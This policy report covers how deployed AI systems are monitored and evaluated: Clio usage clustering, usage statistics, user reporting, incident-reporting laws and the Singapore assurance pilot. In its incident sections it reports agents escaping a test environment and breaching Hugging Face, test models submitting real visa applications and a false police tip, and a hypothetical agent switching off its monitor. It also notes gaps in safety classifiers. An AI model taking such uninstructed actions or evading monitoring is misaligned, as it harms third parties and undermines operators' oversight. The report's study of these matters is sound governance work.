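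6. Describe the clusters. A larger model reads 50 summaries from each cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it. It then writes a short name and a two-sentence description that set the cluster apart.
7. Check privacy. A model rates each description from 1 (it could identify a person) to 5 (it contains only general information), and Clio removes descriptions that contain private information.
8. Build a hierarchy. A model sorts the clusters into broader categories, so an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and move down to a narrower topic.

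The k-means algorithm looks for the grouping that minimises

Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − *μ*₍c(i)₎‖²

where *x*ᵢ is the embedding of summary *i* and *μ*₍c(i)₎ is the average of the cluster that contains it. The algorithm assigns each summary to the nearest average, recalculates the averages and repeats until the groups settle.

Anthropic keeps *k* secret because people who run networks of fake accounts could use it to work out how much activity would escape notice. It hasn't published the minimum cluster sizes either. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries of this kind, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one too small to keep.

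In a hierarchy with *L* levels, each level has (*n*_top/*n*_base)^(1/(*L*−1)) times as many clusters as the one below, where *n*_base and *n*_top are the numbers of clusters at the bottom and top. With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 at the top and three levels, the factor is (10/1,000)^(1/2) = 1/10, so the middle level has about 100 clusters. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so computing costs are unlikely to stop other developers from doing the same.

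### How accurate and private the summaries are

Anthropic tested Clio on conversations that a model had invented about known topics, and on real ones that its staff reviewed.

| Check | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting ordinary conversations into known topics | 19,476 invented conversations on 20 topics | 94% correct, against 5% for guessing |
| Sorting harmful conversations into known topics | 19,488 invented conversations on 18 topics | 84% correct |
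| Accuracy of summaries | 200 real conversations | 96% accurate |
| Fit between conversations and their clusters | 5,904 assignments | About 3% did not clearly belong |
| Private information | 5,000 real conversations | In about 10% of conversations, 1.5% of summaries and no cluster descriptions |
| Accuracy of the privacy checker | 1,237 examples | 98% correct |

Sorting accuracy stayed above 92% in all 15 languages tested. But in these tests, Anthropic gave Clio the list of correct topics for the final step, so the scores don't measure how well Clio finds topics that nobody expected. In a separate run without the list, its categories were mostly sensible, though it put many questions about geopolitics in a cluster that also covered technical support. The test conversations were also written by a model and may be tidier than real ones. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the lower score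 on harmful topics to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both the summaries and the invented conversations.

The most common error in the summaries of real conversations was leaving out some of the user's requests when a long conversation covered several topics. A failure in one part of such a conversation might therefore not appear in the clusters.

The privacy results are encouraging, but Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Differential privacy could provide one by limiting how much any one person's data can change a published result, but Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to apply to written descriptions. Clio instead relies on several layers of protection. Models both remove private details and check for any that remain, so every layer could miss the same kinds of detail, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge.

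### What Clio found about safeguards

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. One such run found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the conversations were part of a spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

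Clio also revealed weaknesses in Anthropic's safety classifiers. Researchers had a Claude model rate each conversation in a random sample for harmfulness from 1 to 5, then compared the average rating of each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, and the clusters where they disagreed pointed to specific errors:

- The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, some harmless programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.
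- They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules forbid.
- They flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

These findings are specific enough to become test cases. A tester could add explicit text in several languages to a prompt set, and harmless CVs to check that a stricter classifier doesn't block them. However, Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's harmfulness ratings as correct. In a check on 200 conversations, those ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ones, so some of the apparent errors may come from the ratings rather than the classifiers. The researchers did not report how much the classifiers improved afterwards.

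### What a public body can and cannot check

A public testing body can use published clusters to choose which tests to build. If many people ask a model to debug code or explain medical results, tests of those tasks deserve priority. Clusters can also reveal uses that test designers hadn't considered. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to discuss care for elderly people, a topic that a tester working only in English could easily overlook.

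The summaries are much less useful for measuring failures. Clio groups conversations by what users wanted, so a cluster called "explain medication instructions" could contain excellent answers, dangerous ones or both. Someone would have to grade the answers to tell them apart. Clio also has no data on what happens after a chat ends, such as whether a patient took the wrong dose.

Rare failures are especially likely to disappear because the minimum cluster sizes that protect privacy remove unusual conversations, including some that a safety tester would most like to see. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't suited to finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

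Without the records, a public body also has to trust that the sample was random, that the cluster names match their contents and that the company published the unflattering clusters. It could test Clio by giving the company invented conversations on known topics and checking whether Clio identifies those topics. This would not expose any user's data, but it wouldn't show whether the company had run Clio on a fair sample of real conversations.

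### Studies of ChatGPT and later reports on Claude

For the main public study of ChatGPT, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI assigned conversations to categories chosen in advance, whereas Clio forms its categories from the data. Fixed categories make it easier to follow changes over time, but they can hide a new kind of use inside an old category.

The study covered about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. According to the HBS AI Institute, software removed identifying information and models then classified the messages, so no one on the research team read them. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the total at 1.5 million conversations and the product's audience at 700 million users a week.

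Chatterji and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% of use. Many benchmarks, however, cover professional tasks such as programming, which made up a relatively small share of ChatGPT's use. Several of the study's researchers worked at OpenAI, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the company's records.

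Anthropic publishes usage reports more often, in a series called the Economic Index. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* from September 2025 gives figures on Claude.ai use in more than 150 countries and every US state, and on use by businesses that connect their own software to Claude through a programming interface (API). Anthropic found that 77% of this business use involved automation, in which the user hands over a task, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai. Tests based on consumer chats would therefore represent business use poorly.

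In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) added measures of how complex tasks were, how much autonomy users gave Claude and how often Claude succeeded. Success rates are more useful to testers than data on topics. But Anthropic measured success by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts, and Claude could count a confident wrong answer as a success.

Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* covered one week in February. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai traffic, down from 24% in November, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. A test set built around the most common tasks would therefore have covered a smaller share of actual use in February than in November.

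Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) tracks use by the hour and classifies what each conversation produced. It also includes the first results from a user survey that Anthropic launched in April because it lacked information about Claude's effects outside the chat. The survey is a step towards linking application data with impact data, though it records only what users believe about those effects.

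The companies' figures are hard to compare. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) estimated how much of the activity in each of several usage studies belonged to computer and mathematical occupations.

| Product | Period | What the study counted | Computer and mathematical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot | January–September 2024 | Conversations | 6.5% |
| ChatGPT | May 2024–June 2025 | Use by occupation, estimated from a chart | 36.6% |
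| Claude.ai | November 2025 | Conversations | 36.0% |
| Claude API | November 2025 | API use | 51.7% |
| OpenRouter, a marketplace for models | May–November 2025 | Tokens (small pieces of text) | 58.0% |
| Comet, Perplexity's browser agent | July–October 2025 | Queries | 30.4% |

Some of these differences are real, since programmers favour certain products, but others come from the studies' methods. The Copilot study matched each activity to several occupations, which spread its results more evenly. The ChatGPT figure looks high beside the small share of programming that Chatterji and colleagues reported, because it counts an occupational category and they counted topics of conversation. Public bodies could make such reports more useful by agreeing with companies on common categories and units.

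### Whether governments receive usage records

None of these company reports and studies describes an arrangement that gives a public body regular access to a developer's usage records, though one could exist without a public announcement. Each company decides what to publish and when.

In 2024, Stein and colleagues suggested that the British and American agreements on model testing could expand to cover deployment data. They cited the UK's Office for National Statistics, which receives regular summaries from payment companies. Under a similar arrangement, AI companies could share monthly totals for each kind of task and counts of flagged conversations, without sharing any users' messages. The Digital Economy Act 2017 also allows the statistics office to require businesses to answer surveys.

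Developers have reasons to resist sharing usage records. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that publishing even Claude's most common uses could help Anthropic's competitors. Privacy law and customer contracts also limit what a company can hand over. Sharing only totals would avoid some of these problems, but a government couldn't use them to inspect the underlying failures.

### Counting the tools that agents use

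Governments can learn something about AI use without records from developers. The *2025 AI Agent Index* describes much of the real-world deployment of agents as opaque to researchers and policymakers. To address this, Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, counted the tools that people publish for agents.

An agent needs tools to do anything beyond producing text, such as sending an email or moving money. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced in November 2024. A program called an MCP server offers one or more tools, and developers often post these servers on public websites.

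Stein searched GitHub, a site for sharing software, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. After removing duplicates and unrelated software, Stein had 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026. A Claude model classified each tool by its purpose and by whether it reads information, analyses it or takes action. Stein used download counts as a rough measure of use.

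Tools for software development and other IT work made up 67% of the total, and servers that mainly offered such tools received 90% of downloads. Tools that take action rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. Tools for open-ended settings, such as controlling a web browser, rose from 41% to 50%. The number of servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

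The payment figures were part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*. These figures can give regulators an early warning. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built the same function into their products. A testing body could use trends like these to choose which tools to give an agent in its next tests.

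But a download shows only that someone installed a server. Stein had download figures for 3,854 servers, about a fifth of the total, and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server, though an agent may use only one of them, or none. On one of the two download sites, 13 servers received 79.3% of the downloads, so a few misclassified servers could distort the results.

Human reviewers agreed with the model's classifications 81% of the time on whether a tool reads, analyses or acts, but only 72% on whether it works in an open-ended setting. The rise in action tools is therefore better supported than the smaller rise in tools for open-ended settings.

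The method also misses private tools, and it can't show what an agent does with a general tool such as a browser. Stein presents it as a way to scan for new developments and decide where to ask for interviews or usage records. It would stop working if agents began writing most of their tools as needed.

### Collecting reports from users

People affected by an AI system can also report problems directly. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal process for combining such reports about a single AI system. Anyone affected by the AI system could submit a report. Whoever runs the process would look for patterns over time and act when the reports met certain conditions.

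For example, a hospital might use an AI scribe, which writes notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Each doctor who finds an error would submit the scribe's text, their corrections and a comment. One mistake about a drug might be isolated, but if many reports involved drugs that patients must take on a schedule, the hospital could warn its doctors and send the evidence to the scribe's developer, who could test for such errors before the next release.

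This approach differs from Clio because it relies on people who have already noticed a problem and who often know things that a model reading the conversation would not. It also differs from most AI incident databases, which collect separate news events about many systems. Dai and colleagues know of no public reporting system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. They cite the American system for reporting vaccine side effects as a working example. Officials look for side effects that people report more often than expected, then investigate whether the vaccine caused them.

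Users' complaints helped alert OpenAI to the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025. The problem affected many people, and examples spread on social media, including some in which the model encouraged users to stop taking medication. Complaints about a fault that affects few users or produces less interesting examples are unlikely to spread this way, but a permanent reporting system could collect them too.

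Reports alone aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, because many people never report problems, some reports are mistaken, and the total number of uses is missing. Suppose doctors submit 40 valid reports of drug errors. If they used the scribe for 4,000 appointments, they reported errors in 1% of them, but if they used it for 400,000, they reported errors in only 0.01%. The hospital can find the number of appointments in its own usage records, but a public body collecting reports about ChatGPT would have to ask OpenAI for the equivalent number.

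## Reporting of incidents and near misses

Summaries of usage records can hide rare failures, and users' complaints seldom explain the cause. An incident report covers a single failure and records what happened, why it happened and what the company did about it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists uses for such reports, including preventing repeat failures, revealing new risks, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance.

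### From detection to shared lessons

A complete report goes through five stages:

1. Someone detects the failure. It may be the developer's monitoring software, an employee, a user or the organisation that suffered the harm.
2. The company preserves the evidence, such as logs, the exact version of the model and the instructions it had. Investigators may not be able to reproduce the failure later, because a model's behaviour varies between runs.
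3. The company notifies the people affected and, if a law or agreement requires it, a public body.
4. Investigators find the cause, including why earlier tests and safeguards missed it.
5. The company or a public body shares the lessons with others who could have the same problem.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats incident reporting and information sharing as separate activities. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines incident reporting as formally notifying a designated government body about an event that meets a set threshold. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, meant to prevent future failures. A company can therefore fulfil a legal duty to report without telling any other developer what it learned.

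Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share some of this information with each other. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Its scope is national security and public safety, so it would probably not cover a chatbot's bad medical advice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how the agreement is used are unclear.

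### What counts as an incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems* found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its working definition covers both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not.

Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories of AI incident at a NIST workshop in May 2026 (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). The first is an attack on an AI system, such as stealing a model or feeding it malicious instructions. The second is harm from the misuse or malfunction of an AI system. Their examples of malfunction include invented facts, sycophancy and operational failures in critical infrastructure.

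In October, three US agencies defined a further category for agents. They were NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the country's networks and infrastructure. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines two kinds of event:

- A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set, whether to define the task or to keep humans in charge. The limits may be explicit or implicit. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act that way.
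- A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

A control incident can happen without affecting anyone outside the company. The same event can fall under one of the three categories but not another, as four invented examples show.

| Event | Attack on an AI system | Harm from misuse or malfunction | Control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
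| An attacker's hidden instructions make an agent leak files | Yes | No | No |
| A chatbot encourages a user to self-harm, and the user does | No | Yes | No |
| An agent switches off its monitor in a sealed test, with no harm | No | No | Yes |
| An agent breaks into another company's systems without instructions to do so | No | Yes, if it causes harm | Yes |

Definitions of near misses vary in the same way. An agent that escapes from a test environment without harming anyone has caused a near miss under the 2025 paper's definition but a full incident under the October one. Anyone adding up near misses from different sources would first have to check which definition each source used.

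Even the agencies' descriptions of control incidents differ. The NSA's press release (2026) describes them as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that relied on this summary might not report an agent that switched off its monitor in a sealed test, although the full definition covers it. Such a report would be especially useful to testers because it reveals a weakness before anyone is harmed.

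### What the laws require

California passed SB 53 in 2025, and New York signed the RAISE Act that December and amended it in 2026. Both laws cover developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act has two sets of reporting duties. One covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The other, in Article 55, requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to show how they meet the Article 55 duty.

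| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Developers of frontier models | Providers of high-risk systems | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| What counts | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | Serious incidents | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches |
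| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | National market surveillance authority | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
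| Shared lessons | Anonymised annual summary by the state | Annual report by the state | Authorities inform the Commission | No routine sharing with other developers |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | First set for August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 or later | Article 55 duty since August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| Must a test change? | No | No | No, but the provider must investigate and correct the fault | No, but an incident can trigger a review of the company's safety framework |

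California's threshold is high. Its four kinds of critical safety incident are:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
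- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of California's incident categories can occur without actual harm. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It includes serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A biased hiring system could therefore cause a serious incident in the EU but would fall far below California's threshold.

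The EU rules also require more on evidence and investigation. A provider of a high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect a later study of the incident's causes. Under the code, a signatory sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days. Its reports cover the chain of events, the root cause, any safeguards that failed, and any patterns from monitoring that seem connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. But neither the code nor the other three regimes requires a company to report a near miss that isn't connected to an incident.

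None of the four explicitly requires a company to add or change a test after an incident. The EU code comes closest, because a company that reviews its safety framework has to reconsider how it assesses risks, though it could still decide that its tests were adequate. The American laws mainly require companies to tell the state what happened. California's first annual summary is not due until 2027, so there is little evidence yet of what can be learned from its reports.

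*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a definition of "incident" that would tie reports to tests more closely. Before releasing a frontier system, its developer would write a "national security case", an evidence-based argument that the system is safe to deploy. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would be an incident. The developer would have 24 hours to notify a government agency, which could demand the information it needed to find the cause.

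Suppose a developer claims that its model will not help users build a biological weapon and cites 2,000 test prompts as evidence. If a user then gets that help by asking in another language, the event weakens the claim, and the developer can see which test failed to support it. The proposal is limited to national security, but a hospital could use the same approach for a claim that its AI scribe records drug doses correctly. However, vague claims are hard to contradict, so a developer could reduce its reporting by promising less.

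### The federal practices and reporting process

The reporting stage of the October practices consists of coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that companies can send information about incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. The agencies could therefore learn of weaknesses that the state laws do not cover.

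The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They may also apply to companies that deploy such agents, but they are less relevant to a company that runs an ordinary customer-service chatbot. A company that follows them should strengthen its containment before it restarts an agent, but it has no duty to publish a new test that others could use.

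The Super Intelligence Force has told developers to report incidents immediately, and the White House is planning a separate process for them to do so. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned the design to Emil Michael, a vice chair and the under secretary for research and engineering at the Department of War. According to Stan, the process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and other problems.

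The threshold, the form and the rules for sharing reports had not yet been designed when Michael took on the task. The task force adopted its charter at the same meeting, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February 2027. Participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but companies still have reason to comply. In an interview for The Information (*Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*), Michael vowed to use executive powers, including export controls, against companies that do not cooperate with the government. Such threats might produce more reports, but a company that fears punishment may also have its lawyers remove the admissions that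 would help investigators most.

Existing cybersecurity law will fill only part of the gap. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents to CISA. The rule implementing it was still awaiting White House review in November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The duty to report will fall on the organisations that are attacked. A power company, for example, may not know that an AI agent broke into its systems or which developer was running the agent.

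NIST is also working on guidance. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the work it plans as a result of its May workshop, including updating its guidelines on responding to cyber incidents, improving the collection of evidence and clarifying the duties of developers, deployers and users. NIST staff had earlier proposed separate recommendations on misuse and malfunction, with a focus on national security and public safety.

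### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident tested the new reporting laws on a real break-in, though one that did not come from ordinary use.

The legal duties that applied were limited. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, reports that California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. This is unsurprising because three of California's four categories require actual harm, and the fourth requires deception and a higher catastrophic risk. New York's law had not taken effect. The October practices did not exist yet and would not have been binding.

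OpenAI notified the EU authorities of a breach that California did not require it to report. This may be because the EU code covers a broader category of events, including serious cybersecurity breaches, which companies are to report within five days even if nobody is hurt. But the EU regime does not require an independent investigation, and companies need not routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

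The investigation that followed was voluntary. GovAI says this and similar inquiries produced concrete lessons about what developers need to change, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, to test models and respond to incidents like this one. The critics would prefer established cybersecurity or incident response firms.

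Specialists in AI safety are better able to work out why a model acted as it did, while a security firm knows how to trace an intrusion and preserve evidence that courts will accept. A joint team could do both. But a developer that hires any of these investigators and sets their questions can leave out embarrassing ones, such as whether managers ignored an earlier warning.

Other evidence from that summer suggests that a useful follow-up would test the monitoring systems as well as the models. Cybersecurity experts told CyberScoop, the news site that published Johnson's article, that the companies' test environments lacked adequate technical controls and outside monitoring. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch the models under test, because there was too much data for people to read. Staff could plant known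 violations in the logs and count how many the monitoring system catches.

Some researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. If so, the published cases are a small and probably unrepresentative sample. GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies their agents had breached. None of the incidents became public through mandatory reports, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

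In September 2026 OpenAI introduced its own framework for reporting misalignment, which is behaviour that departs from what a model's developer intended. It disclosed six more incidents at the same time (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). A company can publish incidents this way much faster than a legislature can pass a law, but the company also sets the threshold for reporting and can change it.

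### The visa applications and the police tip

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by models under test. In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications in all. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one to May and 19 to August. The State Department had processed none of them when the mistake came to light, and it said nobody had compromised its systems.

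In the other case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model reached a Philadelphia police site on 18 July and submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and no one investigated it.

| Case | Occurrence | Detection | Notification |
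|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications | May and August 2026 | By 9 October | By 9 October |
| Police tip | 18 July 2026 | Late September | Early October |

The Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic for taking about two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic did not know about the tip for most of that time. It told the police within about two weeks of finding the tip, so it might well have met a 15-day deadline that ran from discovery. Shorter deadlines would not have helped much, because every deadline in the four regimes starts only when a company learns of the incident or concludes that one has occurred.

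A regulator could encourage faster detection by requiring companies to report when each incident occurred as well as when they discovered it. If one company usually took ten weeks to notice its agents' mistakes and another took two days, the difference would be useful evidence about their monitoring. But a company that never looked for mistakes would have no delays to report, so the regulator would also need to check the monitoring itself, for example by planting violations to see whether the company notices them.

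Neither case appears to have triggered a reporting duty under the state laws, since nobody died or was injured. Both fit the October definition of a control incident fairly well, though the police tip is less clear. Anthropic had forbidden Claude to buy anything, to open or sign in to accounts, to give out personal data and to make destructive submissions. It had not ruled out submitting forms in general, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip therefore counts as a control incident only if sending false information to the police breached an implicit limit. Most people would expect a competent assistant to understand that limit without being told.

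In response to these disclosures, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This protects the public during testing but makes the tests less like real use, where agents have internet access. To learn whether the fault remains, Anthropic or another tester would need a realistic copy of such websites and a grader that fails any agent that submits false information.

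### GovAI's proposals and the objections to them

GovAI's policy brief, published in September 2026, makes seven recommendations for American states and the EU:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and a developer's internal use. Both of the cases above began in tests.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
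4. Make it easier to trace an action to the agent responsible. Without this, a victim of a break-in may not know whom to ask for evidence.
5. Specify which data frontier developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by trying out safe harbours, which limit how others can use a report against the company that made it.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

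The seventh recommendation comes closest to requiring a changed test. A plan to fix a failure could include one, but a developer could also satisfy the recommendation by patching its software. Regulators could close this gap by asking that the final report also include either a test that the old system fails and the repaired one passes, or an explanation of why no such test is possible. For example, the failure might have depended on one deployer's software, or a realistic test might be dangerous.

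One objection to broader reporting is that it leaves engineers less time to repair systems, and a strict deadline takes them away when they are busiest. The EU code partly deals with this by accepting an initial report and a full explanation later. For near misses, regulators could accept a few lines or a monthly total unless the risk was severe.

Sorting serious reports from trivial ones is a harder problem. If the estimate of a thousand escapes in one summer were right and each report took an official two days to read and follow up, the work would occupy about nine people for a year. Officials could overlook a serious report among hundreds of trivial ones. A severity score would help them prioritize, but *Key Practices* lists such scores as a subject for future work. Counts of near misses can also mislead, because a company with good monitoring will report more of them than one that barely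 looks. A regulator that punished high counts would therefore reward poor monitoring.

Disclosing an incident too early can also do harm, because an attacker could exploit an unrepaired flaw described in a public report, and a company's first explanation is often wrong. These are good reasons to delay technical details, but they do not justify failing to tell the people affected. The Philadelphia police could have discarded a false tip within minutes of learning it was false, whether or not Anthropic knew why its model had sent it. Regulators could set the shortest deadline for telling affected people, a longer one for a confidential report to officials, and the longest for a public account after the repair.

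The case for reporting near misses is strong if the reports are short and officials can sort them. The summer's escapes hurt developers' credibility and could have caused serious damage. Earlier near misses might have exposed the same weak containment, though no one has published data on how often they did.

### Smaller developers and deployers

A threshold based on computing power makes sense for catastrophic risks, since the largest training runs tend to produce the most capable models. It works less well for everyday harm, which also depends on how a model is used. A modest model that sets drug doses can do more damage than a frontier model that writes poems. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip, is one of Anthropic's smaller models.

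Reporting by developers alone would also miss failures that only deployers see, such as a wrong dose in an AI scribe's notes. Matias and Zhang propose reporting along the whole supply chain, and the EU's rules for high-risk systems partly meet this proposal. The rules apply to providers of any size, and a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities.

A full investigation would be too much for a small clinic or a five-person start-up. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in 2024 for combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. The law could then require full reports of severe harm from large companies and accept shorter voluntary reports from everyone else. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also considers thresholds for mandatory reporting alongside voluntary channels, drawing on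 nine cases from safety-critical industries.

Reports from small organisations would be most useful to testers if they included the product, the model version, the task, what went wrong and roughly how often people used the system. A clinic, for example, could supply this information in a few minutes. The public body receiving the reports could then group them by model and ask the developer to investigate when several clinics described the same fault.

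## Joint testing of systems already in use

In a joint test, a deployer lets an outside specialist look for failures in a product that people already use or soon will, rather than relying on someone to notice a failure and report it. Singapore ran one of the best-documented programmes of this kind, the Global AI Assurance Pilot, from February to May 2025. NIST has tried adding ordinary users to such tests, and regulators in the UK and the EU supervise trials.

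### How the Singapore pilot worked

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran the pilot with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. The pilot brought together 17 deployers and 16 firms that specialise in testing AI. Some deployers found their own tester, and the foundation introduced the others to theirs. About half of the 33 organisations came from Singapore and the rest from eight other places, including France, the UK and the US.

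Each product had to use at least one large language model or similar model and be either live or in preparation for going live. The tester had to come from outside the organisations that built and deployed the product, and had to test the whole application rather than only the model inside it. Nine of the 17 products were in full production, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. Twelve served the deployers' own staff or other internal users, and in 12 a person remained involved in the work. Most summarised documents or answered questions using a company's files, and only three used agents.

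The deployers decided which risks mattered. The most common was inaccuracy, including incomplete or unstable answers, which was a concern for 15 applications. Unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use were each a concern for nine. The specific concerns depended heavily on the setting. Fourtitude, which supplies a customer-service chatbot to public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, worried about offending religious, cultural and racial sensitivities. A company that screens job candidates worried about bias by sex and race.

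Each pair then had to turn its chosen risks into a test, which meant settling on a metric, a set of inputs and a grader. Three of the pairs made these choices:

| Deployer and tester | Risk | Metric | Test data | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changi General Hospital and SoftServe | Wrong facts or advice in summaries of medical reports | Agreement with experts on key facts and on the recommendation | About 100 anonymised past reports | Rules written in Python |
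| Tookitaki and Resaro | Wrong facts in summaries of suspected money laundering | Precision and recall | 400 samples built from invented data | A model extracts the facts and rules compare them |
| Standard Chartered and PwC | False statements in draft emails to clients | Rates of invention and contradiction | Invented customer profiles | A model, with experts checking a subset |

A metric can seem appropriate but measure the wrong thing. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives the example of "faithfulness", which can mean either that the source supports every statement in an answer or only that the source contradicts none of them. If an email tells a client that she prefers technology shares and her file contains nothing on the subject, the email fails under the first definition but passes under the second.

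Standard Chartered's test of robustness has a similar weakness. The bank's tool produced several emails for the same customer. PwC turned each into an embedding (a list of numbers) and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The result runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean more similar text. But two emails that are identical except that one promises a 5% return and the other 50% would probably score close to 1, and a tool that made the same mistake every time would also score well. PwC needed its separate accuracy test to catch such errors.

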